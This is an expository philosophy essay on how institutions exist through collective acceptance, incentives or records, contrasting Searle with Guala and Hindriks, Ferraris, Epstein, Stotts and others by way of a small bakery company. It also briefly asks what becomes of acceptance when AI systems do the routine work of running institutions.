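# Collective acceptance of institutions and AI systems that run them

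## What does it mean for an institution to exist because people accept it?

Philosophers use the word "institution" for things like money, marriage, courts and companies, which exist only because people treat them as existing. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what kind of existence such things have. One of its most influential theories comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who set it out in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), both listed among his main works in Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)*. Searle held that a shared attitude, collective acceptance, both creates institutions and keeps them going. It seems to follow that people could end an institution by ceasing to accept it. Not everyone starts from collective acceptance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* also covers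 theories built on rational choice and incentives. In Searle's examples, people nearly always do an institution's work as well as accept it. AI systems are now taking over some of that work, so it helps to know exactly what he thought acceptance does.

A baker named Ruth wants to run her bakery as a limited company, whose owners do not personally owe its debts. She files papers with the public registry, and a company called Northgate Bread now exists. The company appoints Owen as its director and opens a bank account. When Owen borrows money on its behalf to buy an oven, the company owes the debt. The oven is the only sizeable new physical object, but the theory also has to explain the company, the office of director, the account and the debt.

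### Two kinds of fact

The oven's weight of 400 kilograms is a brute fact, which holds whatever anyone thinks. Northgate Bread's debt of 30,000 euros to the bank is an institutional fact, which holds only because a group accepts it. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) offers a rough test for telling them apart, which is whether the fact could have held if there had never been any conscious agents. The earth and the moon could still have attracted each other, but there could have been no debts. He calls the test rough because thoughts also need conscious agents, even though they don't depend on what other people think about them. Ruth can think that a piece of paper is a twenty-euro note whether or not anyone thinks that she thinks so. Institutions therefore rest on real states of mind, and the puzzle is how those states together make an institution such as a bank exist.

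The debt needs minds in order to exist, but it is not a matter of opinion, and anyone who denies it is wrong. Searle separates the question of how a thing exists from the question of whether claims about it are true or false. A pain exists only because someone feels it, but it can still be true that someone is in pain. Ruth cannot cancel the loan by deciding not to believe in it, because the loan depends on other people's belief as well as hers.

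### From a shared task to a status

Searle explains institutions using a few simple elements, beginning with collective intentionality, the capacity to believe, want or intend something together. (In philosophy, "intentionality" means the way a mental state is about something.) A violinist in an orchestra, for example, plays her part as part of *our* playing the symphony, rather than merely playing at the same time as the others. Searle treats this "we" as basic, and denies that it can be built from many separate "I intend"s plus each person's knowledge of the others. Leezenberg (2011) objects in *The Contract of Language* that this leaves open how a group becomes a "we". The objection is fair, and it matters whenever it is unclear who belongs to the group. Collective intentionality cannot be what sets institutions apart, because Searle also finds it in a wolf pack on the hunt.

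People also assign functions to things. One person can use a stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench because it is solid and about the right height. Other objects can't perform their function through their physical features alone. Searle gives the example of a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people in and out because it is hard to climb, but over the years it crumbles into a line of stones. Anyone could step over the stones, but people still treat them as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones now do what the wall did, but only because people accept that they have the status of a boundary.

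Searle calls this a status function, meaning a function that a person or thing can perform only because others accept that it has a certain status. He thinks status functions are what separate human societies from those of other animals. The oven's function is an ordinary one, since it bakes by getting hot. Owen's power to sign for the company is a status function because it depends on other people's acceptance, so examining Owen would not reveal it.

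### X counts as Y in context C

When people assign statuses regularly, they follow a rule, whose general form Searle writes as "X counts as Y in context C". He calls such rules constitutive because they create the thing they govern. Checkmate, for example, could not exist without the rules of chess. A rule about which side of the road to drive on, by contrast, only regulates something people could already do.

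When Ruth delivers a signed form and a fee to the registry (X), this counts as applying to found a company (Y) in a country whose law provides for it (C). Without that law, she would only be handing over a form and some money.

Searle admits that the rule looks too slight to support a civilisation, but he answers that people can apply it repeatedly. The Y at one level can be the X at the next. For example, certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as entering a contract. At the bakery, marks on paper count as Owen's signature, his signature counts as the company's agreement to a loan, and once the bank pays out, that agreement counts as the basis of a debt. The person acting at each step often needs a status too. In Leezenberg's example, a civil servant can marry couples only because someone has first made her a civil servant.

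Institutional facts also form networks. Searle has money in a bank account, his university put it there, and he uses it to pay taxes and credit card bills. Almost every item in that list is a further institutional fact. Northgate Bread's account likewise presupposes a bank, a currency and a register of companies, so nobody could accept the account alone.

The company itself fits the formula badly. It has an address, owners and a director, but it is not any of these, so there is no X that counts as the company. Searle took this point from the philosopher Barry Smith and came to describe a company as a status with no physical bearer. His rivals have used this concession against him. He thinks it does not undermine his account, because the point of a status is the power it gives to people, and those people are easy to identify.

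### Powers and reasons

A status brings rights, duties, permissions and authority, which Searle calls deontic powers. Some are positive, such as Owen's right to sign contracts for the company, and others are negative, such as the duty to repay a loan. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) ties these powers to the rule about X and Y, arguing that when we assign a status, we accept that a person who stands in the right relation to X has the power to do something. He writes this as "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A is an action.

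Who are "we"? Gouvea, in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, quotes the answer from Searle's 1995 book: the people who take part in the fact must go on accepting it, and so must enough of the community around them. Searle puts no figure on "enough". Applied to the bakery, his scheme comes out like this:

| Step | X | Y | Context | Power created | Who must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
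| Ruth files papers | A signed form and a fee, delivered to the registry | An application to found a company | A country whose law lets anyone apply this way | Ruth may expect a decision, and the registry has a duty to give one | Ruth, the registry's staff, the courts |
| The company exists | The registrar's entry in the register (nothing counts as the company itself) | The founding of Northgate Bread | The same company law | The company may own things, make contracts and owe money; Ruth does not owe its debts | Officials, the courts, and enough of the people who might trade with it |
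| It appoints a director | A resolution that Ruth signs as sole shareholder | Owen's appointment | The company's own rules, under company law | Owen may sign for the company and must serve its interests | Ruth, Owen, the bank, suppliers, the courts |
| It opens an account | An agreement that Owen signs, and a new entry in the bank's records | The company's account | Banking law and the bank's terms | The company may pay and receive money, and the bank must carry out its orders | Owen, the bank's staff, and everyone who takes a bank transfer as payment |
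| It owes a debt | Owen's signature on a loan agreement, and the bank's payment | The company's debt | Contract law | The bank has a right to repayment and the company a duty to repay | Owen, the bank, the courts, and enough of the public for a court's judgment to have effect |

In practice, some of the people in the last column may accept a status while others do not. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto. In many poor countries, families live on land that all their neighbours recognise as theirs, but they have no title deed. The neighbours keep off the land, so the status is real and gives the family some power. But the bank will not lend against the land, because the family's powers stop where the wider society asks for official proof. If everyone on Ruth's street took Northgate Bread for a company but the registry did not, she would be in much the same position.

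Searle claims that deontic powers give people reasons for action that do not depend on what they want. Suppose an instalment falls due in March and Owen would rather spend the money on a second oven. If he recognises the debt, he recognises a reason to pay, whether or not he feels like paying. *Human Social Reality and Language* uses the lecture itself as an example. Searle had promised to give it, so he woke that morning with a reason to go, however much he might have preferred to stay in bed or visit a museum. Obligations also persist when nobody is thinking about them. A promise made today for next week still holds overnight, while everyone concerned is asleep.

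Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, argues that a reason can move people to do what they do not want to do, because recognising the reason can produce a desire to act on it. Someone keeping a promise recognises the reason first and may then come to want to act on it, whereas for someone drinking a beer, the desire is itself the reason. He compares the promise-keeper to a person who comes to believe something unwelcome because the evidence is overwhelming. He grants that many people recognise their obligations and do nothing about them.

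Searle thinks that a debt is something owed, and that an economist who says Owen pays because defaulting would leave him worse off has left this out. He also points out that the wish for money or office depends on other people's recognition. Money is worth having only if the flour merchant takes its transfer as a reason to hand over the flour, and without such recognition, Searle writes, "your power is not worth a damn". He seems right about what people mean by a debt, but that does not settle why they pay. He calls his work conceptual analysis as opposed to empirical generalisation, and it would take empirical evidence to find out how many loans people repay out of a sense of obligation and how many out of fear of the bailiff.

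### Making something so by saying so

In his later work, Searle added a claim about how language relates to the world. Most things people say have one of two relations to it, which he calls directions of fit. A statement such as "the oven is hot" is supposed to match how things are. An order such as "heat the oven", or a promise to heat it, is supposed to get someone to change how things are. A declaration does both at once. When the chair of a meeting says "the meeting is adjourned", the chair adjourns it by describing it as adjourned. Likewise, the officials who put the line about legal tender on American banknotes were declaring the notes legal tender, not reporting a fact they had discovered.

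Searle claims that people create and maintain all institutional facts through representations of this form, which he calls status function declarations. They need not be solemn or even explicit. If colleagues keep saying that nothing can be decided until Sally arrives, they are treating her as the boss, and she may become the boss without any rule for choosing one. Searle's account covers cases that "X counts as Y" handled awkwardly, such as the company. Gouvea quotes a form of declaration that suits the company well, in which we make it the case that anyone who meets certain conditions can create a thing with a certain status by declaring it. A legislature did this when it passed the company law. When Ruth files, she uses a declaration that other people made, perhaps before she was born.

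The claim that language also maintains institutions is weaker. Searle's evidence is that people who want to change institutions try to change the vocabulary, as the Russian revolutionaries did when they replaced the old forms of address with "comrade". On this view, every invoice addressed to Northgate Bread helps a little to keep it in existence. Gouvea objects that a declaration is an event, so it cannot maintain anything once it is over. A document recording the declaration doesn't solve the problem, since it has legal force only because people give it that status, and a second document certifying the first would need a third. People can also keep using the words after an institution has ended, as historians do when they speak of pharaohs. And a status can arise with no declaration at all. Gouvea imagines an old judge at a wedding whose ramblings the guests mistake for the pronouncement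 of marriage. They cheer, the judge is too embarrassed to correct them, and from then on everyone there treats the couple as married.

Gouvea concludes that institutions last because people recognise the underlying rules, and that declarations also depend on recognition, because only someone whose authority people recognise can make one succeed. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) goes further and finds the notion of a status function declaration more confusing than enlightening. That may be too harsh, since declarations explain rather well how Northgate Bread came to exist on a particular day. But Gouvea's account better explains why it still exists, which depends on people continuing to accept it.

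A related dispute is whether acceptance requires words. Searle thinks it requires symbols of some sort. His dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown, because the physical event isn't a touchdown until someone represents it as one. Tieffenbach, in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, agrees that acceptance requires representation but doubts that the representation must be linguistic. For example, players could keep score by folding down their fingers. Searle would count this as language in a broad sense, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as language.

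### What acceptance covers

*A Realer Institutional Reality* (Flynn, 2012) quotes Searle's statement that acceptance "does not imply approval": people often go along with institutions they dislike and might even wish to destroy. Ruth's flour merchant may think limited liability is a swindle, but he accepts the company if he makes out his invoices to Northgate Bread and does not send them to Ruth's house. He may do this out of prudence, indifference or apathy.

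Leezenberg thinks this counts too much as acceptance. His example is an employer who says "You're fired!". Searle's 1995 analysis gives this the form "we no longer accept" that this person has an employee's rights, and the "we" includes the sacked worker. But the worker may not have agreed to anything, and may only see no way to fight the decision. Leezenberg argues that giving consent and resignation the same logical form hides the difference between legitimate power and domination. The objection is serious if acceptance is meant to show that an institution is rightful, but less so if acceptance is only meant to explain why the institution exists, since the worker's pay stops whether they consent or are merely resigned. It is harder to say how widely that reply applies, and whether it still works under a dictator.

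People can also accept an institution without thinking about it. Experienced chess players do not recite the rules to themselves, and shoppers do not reflect on the nature of money. Searle explains this by the Background, a set of skills and habits that practice has fitted to the rules but that contain no beliefs about them. Gouvea argues that a competent chess player must have some representation of the rules, even if it is not conscious, because someone who slides a horse-shaped piece across a board with no idea how knights move has not intentionally moved a knight. Gouvea concedes that this argument depends on a particular view of what it is to interact with something, and may not be strong enough to refute Searle. On Searle's view, the bank clerk who processes Northgate Bread's payments could accept the company just by being skilled at that task, while on Gouvea's view she must also take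 it to be a company, even if not consciously.

People can accept a whole system without knowing about each case it covers. Hardly anyone in town knew about Northgate Bread on the day the registrar registered it. But they accepted company law, or just the general idea that there are companies and an office that registers them, and that was enough for the entry to make Northgate Bread a company. Tieffenbach imagines a football match in which everyone present has a moment's amnesia just as a player scores a touchdown. No one records the points or even thinks of them, yet it seems that the team has scored and that leaving the points off the board would be unfair. Similarly, in Gouvea's example, a tenant and a landlord may both have forgotten a clause about damage to the apartment, but it still binds them because they signed the contract.

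So the acceptance that supports an institutional fact may be many steps removed from it. Flynn traces such a chain in the United States. The president may command the army because he is president, and he is president because of a vote and an oath, which count because of the Constitution. The Constitution is valid because the states ratified it, and ratification by nine states was enough because the Constitution says so. This last step is circular, so the only thing left to cite within the system of rules is that people accept it. Owen's signature depends on the same kind of chain, which runs from his appointment to the company's rules and eventually to a constitution he has probably never read. Searle thinks this inattention is a sign of health. When a political system works well, its statuses become "part of the furniture", and they tend to work best when people do not notice them.

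But if people can keep an institution in existence without attending to it, they need not be the ones who run it either. In Searle's formula, "We accept (S has power (S does A))", we accept and S acts, but the formula doesn't require these to be the same people. At Ruth's bakery, Owen both accepts that the company owes the money and pays it. The overlap is smaller at the bank, because the account consists of computer records, which Searle regards as representations of money and not as the money itself. Suppose that software prepares the company's filings, pays the instalments and negotiates the next loan with the bank's software, and that nobody at the company or the bank looks at any of this for years. Searle denied that running a program is enough to give a machine a mind, so he would say that only the people accept the institution, even though the machines do nearly all the work of running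 it. If acceptance keeps institutions in existence, what happens when people accept an institution but AI systems run it?

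## Are institutions held up by acceptance, by incentives or by records?

If people accept an institution and machines run it, its future depends on what was keeping it in existence. Searle thought acceptance kept institutions in existence. Some of his critics think Northgate Bread lasts because nobody who deals with it would gain by ignoring it. Others think it lasts because the registry and the bank keep records of it. If they are right, a fire at the registry could threaten it more than any change in what people think.

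### A border made of sand

Game theorists often describe institutions as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them. Another tradition, which includes the economist Douglass North, describes institutions as rules. The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks combine the two by defining an institution as a rule in equilibrium, partly because a rule can stay on the books and have no effect. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Ten ministers proposed to repeal it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. In many North American states the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but a lot of drivers go faster, because it would be pointless for the police to fine everyone who drives at 67. Drivers and police have in effect settled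 on a limit of about 75, which is the rule in force.

Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, explain how such a rule could arise with a story about cattle. Two herding peoples, whom they name the Nuer and the Dinka, live on opposite sides of a river. Each grazes its own side, because it is hard to move cows across the water. Then the river dries up, and either people can graze anywhere in the valley. For each patch of land, both must now decide whether to graze it. If both do, they fight and get nothing. If neither does, they avoid a fight but waste the grass. The payoffs are as follows, with the Nuer's first:

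| | Dinka graze | Dinka do not graze |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer do not graze | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The best outcomes are the two in which one side grazes and the other gives way, and both are equilibria. But the two peoples are in identical positions, so neither has a reason to be the one that gives way. If each tossed a coin in private to decide whether to graze, they would reach one of the good outcomes only half the time, and each would average 1, no more than it would get by never grazing.

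A single coin tossed in public would work better. If heads means the Nuer graze and tails means the Dinka do, and each side knows the other has seen the coin, they never clash and never waste the grass. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Each player bases its move on a shared signal, and neither gains by ignoring the signal while the other follows it.

The valley already contains a signal, the dry riverbed. The Nuer can graze a patch if it lies to the north and leave it alone if it lies to the south, while the Dinka do the reverse. If a patch is equally likely to lie on either side, adding these strategies gives a larger game:

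| | Dinka graze | Dinka do not graze | Dinka graze only in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Nuer do not graze | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Nuer graze only in the north | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If the Dinka keep to the south, the Nuer do best by keeping to the north. They then get 2 in the north and 1 in the south, an average of 1.5. If they graze everywhere, they get 2 in the north and 0 in the south, where they have to fight, so they average 1. If they never graze, they also get 1. The same reasoning applies to the Dinka, so the strip of sand now works as a border even though cattle can cross it.

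The border in this story lasts as long as each people prefers half the valley to a fight, expects the other to keep to its half, and can still see where the river ran. Nobody declares anything or assigns a status to the sand. The model doesn't explain why the herders follow the riverbed rather than, say, the weather. Guala and Hindriks think the riverbed stands out because it was once a real barrier, and they leave it to history, psychology and biology to explain why people notice some signals and not others.

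### From the riverbed to "counts as"

Searle would say that herders who treat a riverbed as a grazing boundary do not yet own anything. Guala and Hindriks answer that ownership is a name for what the herders are already doing. They introduce an artificial word, "property*", with a star to show that it means much less than real property, and define it with two rules. The base rule gives the condition for using the word, which is that land north of the river is the Nuer's property*. The status rule gives the consequence, which is that only the Nuer graze land that is their property*. Together they amount to one of Searle's constitutive rules, in which land north of the river (X) counts as the Nuer's property* (Y) in this valley (C), except that the meaning of Y is now explicit. Without the new word, the two rules reduce to the one the herders were already following, that only the Nuer graze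 land north of the river.

The word is useful because real owners may also plough their land, rent it out or sell it, and listing all this every time would be tedious. Driving on the left involves only one rule, which may be why it has no common name, although Guala and Hindriks suggest "leftism". On this view, "Northgate Bread" is shorthand for a long list of conditional strategies. For example, if the registry lists the company, the flour merchant invoices the company rather than Ruth, and if the company defaults, the bank sues it rather than her.

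Debts need something more, because Owen could gain by keeping the bank's money. Guala and Hindriks model this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. A shared signal does not help, because each player still gains by cheating. They therefore subtract a penalty from the payoff of anyone who breaks the rule. If the penalty is large enough, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although mutual cheating remains one too. The penalty might be a guilty conscience, other people's resentment or legal punishment, and Guala and Hindriks deliberately do not specify which. The company's debt is secure as long as the penalty for default, whatever its form, outweighs the gain.

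### What defenders of acceptance reply

Searle thought that this translation lost the right to the land. The herders' strategies are instructions about when to graze, but an owner doesn't have to use a field to keep owning it. Guala and Hindriks restate the rule so that the Nuer *may* graze the north and the Dinka may not, with the cost of breaking the rule standing in for the prohibition, but Searle did not accept that a right is a cost. He also pointed out that real property is often distributed very unjustly. Everyone in the valley benefits from respecting the border, whereas a landless labourer might do better by seizing part of an estate. Guala and Hindriks can answer that sanctions change the labourer's payoffs, but this makes the theory depend heavily on whoever imposes the sanctions.

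Promises were Searle's favourite counterexample. He said his reason for keeping a promise was that he had made it, and that he would have the same reason if most people broke most of theirs. He is probably right about that. But he also agreed with Kant that the institution of promising would cease to exist if everybody broke every promise. So even on Searle's own account, the institution's survival depends on how other people behave, which equilibrium theory explains well.

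Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018) defend Searle in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* by arguing that signals depend on meanings people have already accepted. Nothing in the physics of red light conveys "stop", so drivers must already have given the colour that meaning. If an equilibrium needs a signal and the signal needs a status, Guala's theory presupposes Searle's. This argument works for traffic lights but less well for the riverbed, which the herders could follow out of habit. It fails for the speckled wood butterfly, an example Hindriks and Guala use. When a male enters a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, they skirmish briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. This is also a correlated equilibrium, with order of arrival as the signal, but it presumably involves no acceptance by either butterfly.

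Hindriks and Guala do not want to say that butterflies have institutions, because butterflies can follow only this one signal, whereas people keep inventing new ones. Hindriks and Guala therefore require participants to be able to represent the rule in symbols. This requirement fits awkwardly with *A Unified Social Ontology*, which counts the grazing convention as an institution even though imitation alone could sustain it. The requirement also brings them closer to Searle. They even suggest defining collective acceptance as whatever mental states an institution needs, which might be no more than preferences, expectations and common knowledge.

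Searle may have moved towards them as well. Guala and Hindriks read his 2010 book as giving up the idea that acceptance involves a commitment, although Mäkelä and colleagues cite the same book for the opposite view. Guala published a full version of his theory in 2016. If it succeeds, it would make theories of joint intentionality superfluous, according to the review of *Understanding Institutions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That would remove the need for a special "we" attitude, but the herders would still need other attitudes, because they have to expect things of one another.

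### Debts without bodies

Unlike the border, which has the sand, a debt has nothing physical to rest on. Barry Smith, from whom Searle took the point about companies, also made it about debts and bank money in their published debate, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), which shares its title with Searle's book. The book had said that money could take the form of traces on a computer disk. Smith objects that nobody can buy anything with such a trace. The trace records money, just as an IOU records a debt, and some debts have no written record at all. Smith thinks that erasing the traces of an unwritten debt from people's brains would not cancel it, so on his view the debt does not consist of those traces.

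He also imagines a Dutch painting that turns up in a family's cellar in Genoa. After a ten-year investigation finds no competing claim, the family receives documents that prove its ownership. But if the family owns the painting now, the painting was also theirs during the ninety years before, when there were no documents.

Searle conceded the point about disk traces but did not think the other cases undermined his account. He held that an institution may need an X to come into existence but does not need one to continue, just as a promise outlasts the sound of the words. Once created, institutional facts "continue to exist as long as they are recognized". In his 2010 book Searle loosened the formula further, replacing X with anything that satisfies certain conditions, and for companies he relied on status function declarations, which need no X.

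The reply is consistent, but it makes Searle's account rely more heavily on acceptance. A banknote still exists when people stop thinking about it. If a company has no physical body, and its records only represent it, then on Searle's account only recognition keeps it in existence. Nobody recognised the family's ownership during those ninety years, so people must instead have recognised the general rules about buying and inheriting paintings.

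The economist Tony Lawson thinks Searle gave up too much by refusing to speak of social objects and speaking only of institutional facts. In *Comparing Conceptions of Social Ontology*, Lawson (2015) compares a community to a house. A heap of bricks gives no shelter until a builder arranges them, so the arrangement makes a real difference. Matching rights and obligations arrange the people in a community, as when a lecturer's right to borrow a book goes with someone else's obligation to issue it. Lawson thinks people's capacity to trust and be trustworthy holds all this together, whereas Searle gives that role to status functions. Lawson's account fits a bakery with a dozen staff more naturally than a shelf company, which is registered to be sold later and has hardly any people to arrange.

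### The record as the thing itself

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris draws a bolder conclusion from the missing X. In *Documentality* (English edition 2013), he argues that a social object is an inscribed act, and that records have the role Searle gave to collective intentionality. The act must involve at least two people, or a person and a machine acting for someone, and it must be recorded on paper, in a computer file or in the memory of those involved. On this view, Northgate Bread is Ruth's application and the registrar's decision, as the register preserves them.

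Records offer a simple explanation of how obligations survive while people are asleep or have forgotten them. If there were no record, even in memory, of how much Northgate Bread borrowed and from whom, nobody could collect or repay the loan, and it is hard to see what would be left of the debt.

But people can also destroy a record without destroying the right. Smith and Searle discuss East Germany, where officials between 1945 and 1949 painted over old entries in the land registers or removed the pages, and wrote in new titles. After reunification the earlier owners claimed their property anyway. In Kleinmachnow, near Berlin, West Germans claimed 80 per cent of the private houses. A man who had fled the East in 1977 claimed a house in Schildow although his entry had disappeared from the register. An army officer who had bought the house from the local government also held a title to it,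 and the case was still open three years after reunification. If ownership had consisted of the entry in the register, the earlier owners would have had no basis for their claims.

Ferraris could reply that other records had survived, such as deeds, letters and memories, and the owners would indeed have had a much weaker case without them. But if memories count as records, the theory requires little more than somebody remembering, so it is hard to distinguish from a theory about attitudes. Records can also outlast what they record. Collectors buy share certificates of companies that closed a century ago, but nobody will pay a dividend on them. An institution lasts only if somebody keeps treating its records as binding, and Ferraris's formula does not explain why anybody would.

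### What makes it a company, and what makes that the test

The American philosopher Brian Epstein argues in *The Ant Trap* (2015) that philosophers have treated two questions as one. The first is why Northgate Bread is a company. It is a company because Ruth filed the right form and the registrar entered the company in the register. In Epstein's terms, these facts *ground* the fact that it exists. The second question is why a form and a register entry are enough to create a company. The answer might include a vote in the legislature, the courts' habit of applying statutes, and perhaps the public's acceptance of both. These facts *anchor* the conditions for being a company.

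In these terms, Searle's theory is mostly about anchors. Acceptance sets the conditions, and other facts determine what meets them. Records are often grounds. Searle and Ferraris may therefore disagree less than they appear to, since an entry in the register can make Northgate Bread a company while acceptance makes such entries count.

Epstein does not think that attitudes have to play either role. According to *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions* (Stotts, 2026), he holds that various kinds of mental states can give rise to institutional facts, but that such facts can also hold without depending on any mental state. Suppose Northgate Bread's oven cracks one night, leaving the company with debts greater than the value of everything it owns. By that measure the company is insolvent, partly because of the crack, although nobody will know until morning.

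Epstein's distinction also separates two ways for a company to end. The registrar can strike Northgate Bread off the register, which removes a ground for that company alone, or the country can abandon its company law, which removes an anchor for all companies. It is less clear whether an anchor has to persist. A vote in 1985 remains a fact about 1985 whatever people think now, but a statute that every court ignores looks like the French law on trousers. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects that anchoring is only another kind of grounding. Even if he is right, it is still useful to distinguish what the registrar could change from what would take a change in the whole legal system.

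### Being wrong about one's own institutions

If acceptance makes an institution what it is, it seems that the people who accept it could never be wrong about it. In his exchange with Searle, Smith imagines that he has murdered a homeowner, hidden her body and altered the registration documents. Everyone now believes he owns the house, and the register lists him as the owner, but he is not. Searle answers that people also accept criteria for who owns what, and that these criteria should prevail over what people believe about a particular house. The answer works, but it means that acceptance of a general rule can outweigh everyone's opinion about a particular case.

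Guala's objection concerns whole kinds of thing, such as money. It draws on the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who argued that realism about a kind requires that its boundaries not depend on anyone's concept of it, that people's beliefs about its nature could all be badly wrong, and that the conditions for belonging to it could be unknown to everyone. Gold meets this standard, but money does not if it is money because people believe it is. As Mäkelä and colleagues reconstruct the argument, Guala adds that science can study only kinds that do not depend in this way on how we represent them. Since economists evidently do study money, he concludes that the acceptance view must be false.

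Mäkelä and colleagues reply that accepting something as money takes very little understanding. People need to know roughly that they can buy things with these notes, but they can be ignorant or mistaken about what money is in the economist's sense. They accept their own currency and need no view about money in general. Thomasson instead grants that a community has some protection from error about the institutions it creates, but thinks social scientists still have as much to discover as ever, including harmful effects that nobody intended or noticed.

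Her example of a recession shows how this is possible. There could be no recessions without money and trade, which on her view depend on collective intentionality, but an economy could be in recession without anyone having beliefs about recessions, or even the concept of one. Searle said much the same in 2010, when he described recessions as systematic fallout from facts that people do accept. Nobody gives the economy the status of being in recession, and being in recession brings no rights or duties. The example is therefore compatible with the acceptance view, provided that the view covers only the underlying facts.

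Stotts imagines a harder case, a court system set up to promote justice. Most of its judges and lawyers proudly believe that it does, but a small racialised group makes up a large share of the prisoners because of harsher sentences, misunderstandings in the courtroom and a long history of economic disadvantage. The system is racist, although few of its members think so. Stotts allows that Thomasson could treat this like the recession, since people accept that judges may pass sentence and the oppression follows from the sentences they pass. But a recession happens to an economy, whereas the racism seems to be part of what this court system is. Acceptance can explain why the judges have the power to imprison people but not why the system has the character it does, and its members' own descriptions are poor evidence of that character.

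In Stotts's other case, everyone believes in an institution that does nothing. The leaders of a violent sport announce a new watchdog, a body of doctors who will each attend a game and stop it if serious injury is likely. Nobody ever assigns a doctor to a game, but spectators and leaders assume that the doctors are there. Stotts concludes that the watchdog does not exist. Hindriks has argued that an institution can exist while nobody occupies it, as the papacy does between popes. Stotts replies that the rest of the Church carries on in the meantime. A defender of acceptance could say that the office of watchdog exists and that any doctor who turned up with the right credentials could stop play. That may be right, but the office would not protect players while no doctors attend.

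Stotts takes such cases to show that institutions consist of people and what they do. Their behaviour must fall into interlocking roles that together make some result more likely. The people in these roles must copy some of what earlier holders did, at least one role must have passed from one holder to another, and some other arrangement must have been about as easy to adopt at the start. An ant colony does not qualify because ants do not learn their roles from one another. Beliefs may cause the behaviour, but they are not part of what makes it an institution. Stotts accepts that machines without consciousness could in principle have institutions.

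The theory fits the court and the watchdog well but new companies badly. Northgate Bread might not qualify as an institution until Owen resigns and somebody replaces him, although it has owed the bank money since the day it took the loan. Stotts can reply that the company is already a social structure and that its authority may be legitimate. But then the debt, which is what the bank cares about, does not depend on whether the company is an institution in Stotts's sense.

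The theories require different things to persist if Northgate Bread is to last:

| Theory | What must persist | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, Thomasson | Acceptance of the company, or of the rules that make it one | Attitudes |
| Guala and Hindriks | Incentives to follow the rules, the expectation that others will, and a signal that everyone can read | Behaviour and incentives, with some attitudes |
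| Stotts | People who go on copying the roles | Behaviour |
| Ferraris | A trace of the founding act, on paper, in a file or in memory | Records |
| Lawson | Shared practices, matching rights and obligations, and trust | A mixture |
| Epstein | The facts that make it a company, and whatever sets the conditions for being one | A mixture that varies from case to case |

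## Whose acceptance counts, and what happens when it is withdrawn?

Suppose a general seizes power in Ruth's country. He suspends the constitution, puts his face on the banknotes and orders every company to pay a levy to the army. Almost everybody outside the army detests him. But the registry stays open, the courts keep enforcing debts, and Owen pays the levy out of Northgate Bread's account. Searle held that an institutional fact lasts only while the people directly involved and enough of the wider community accept it. The levy is an institutional fact and hardly anyone seems to accept it, so either Searle was wrong or his notion of acceptance is very broad.

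### Institutions under a dictator

Xiaoqiang Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality* (2009), argues that Searle treats features of democracies as features of all societies. Searle's examples tend to be orchestras, football games and legislatures, which people join more or less freely. Han thinks the idea of collective acceptance implies a minimal sense of democracy, with some equality in making decisions and some freedom from coercion. He grants that dictators can be popular and that Nazism and communism both had wide support in their early years. His problem cases are regimes that have lost such support but still issue money, appoint judges and amend the constitution.

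Searle might reply that the rulers' acceptance is enough. Han answers that this violates Searle's own condition that the wider community accept the institution. Members of the Chinese Communist Party can perhaps sustain the party's constitution by accepting it, but the constitution of the People's Republic applies to the whole population, most of whom are not party members. If Searle limits the relevant community to the rulers, he also has to explain why some people's agreement creates institutions and other people's does not.

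Searle held that the ruled do accept the power over them. In a 2002 lecture, *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, he said that all political power, "though exercised from above, comes from below", and he repeated the claim in *Making the Social World*. He applied it to dictatorships as much as to democracies. Hitler and Stalin were obsessed with security, he argued, because they could never take their subjects' acceptance for granted and had to maintain it with rewards, punishments and terror. He rejected Mao's slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, arguing that a lone man with a gun is among the least powerful people in a community. The gun becomes useful when its owner belongs to an organised group, which already has ranks and orders that its members accept.

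Han agrees that soldiers obey the man behind the desk because they accept his rank. But Han sees no reason to think that the crowd facing the soldiers accepts anything of the kind, and he seems to be right. Searle himself says in his 2010 book, as Flynn reports, that a government can hold the other institutions together only by maintaining "a constant threat of physical force".

Whether Searle's answer works depends on what counts as "acceptance". If grudging compliance counts, as Searle usually intended, the general's subjects accept him every time they pay. Testa points out in *Ontology of the False State* that Searle uses "recognition" and "acceptance" as synonyms and never analyses either. This matters because Searle requires more than compliance in his 2002 lecture. He says there that soldiers occupying a foreign country have political relations with one another, but not with the people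 they occupy unless those people come to recognise the occupiers' status as valid. People who merely follow the occupiers' orders, he says, act from fear and prudence.

A Soviet citizen in 1937 who privately thought Stalin a usurper and obeyed to stay alive was in the same position as someone under occupation. He did not accept the regime by the standard used in the occupation example, but he did if grudging compliance counts as acceptance. Searle needs this wider standard to save his claim about dictators. However, he also wants acceptance to give people reasons that do not depend on what they want, and a man who obeys to avoid a labour camp has a reason that depends entirely on wanting to avoid it. The wider standard therefore keeps the theory true but removes much of its content.

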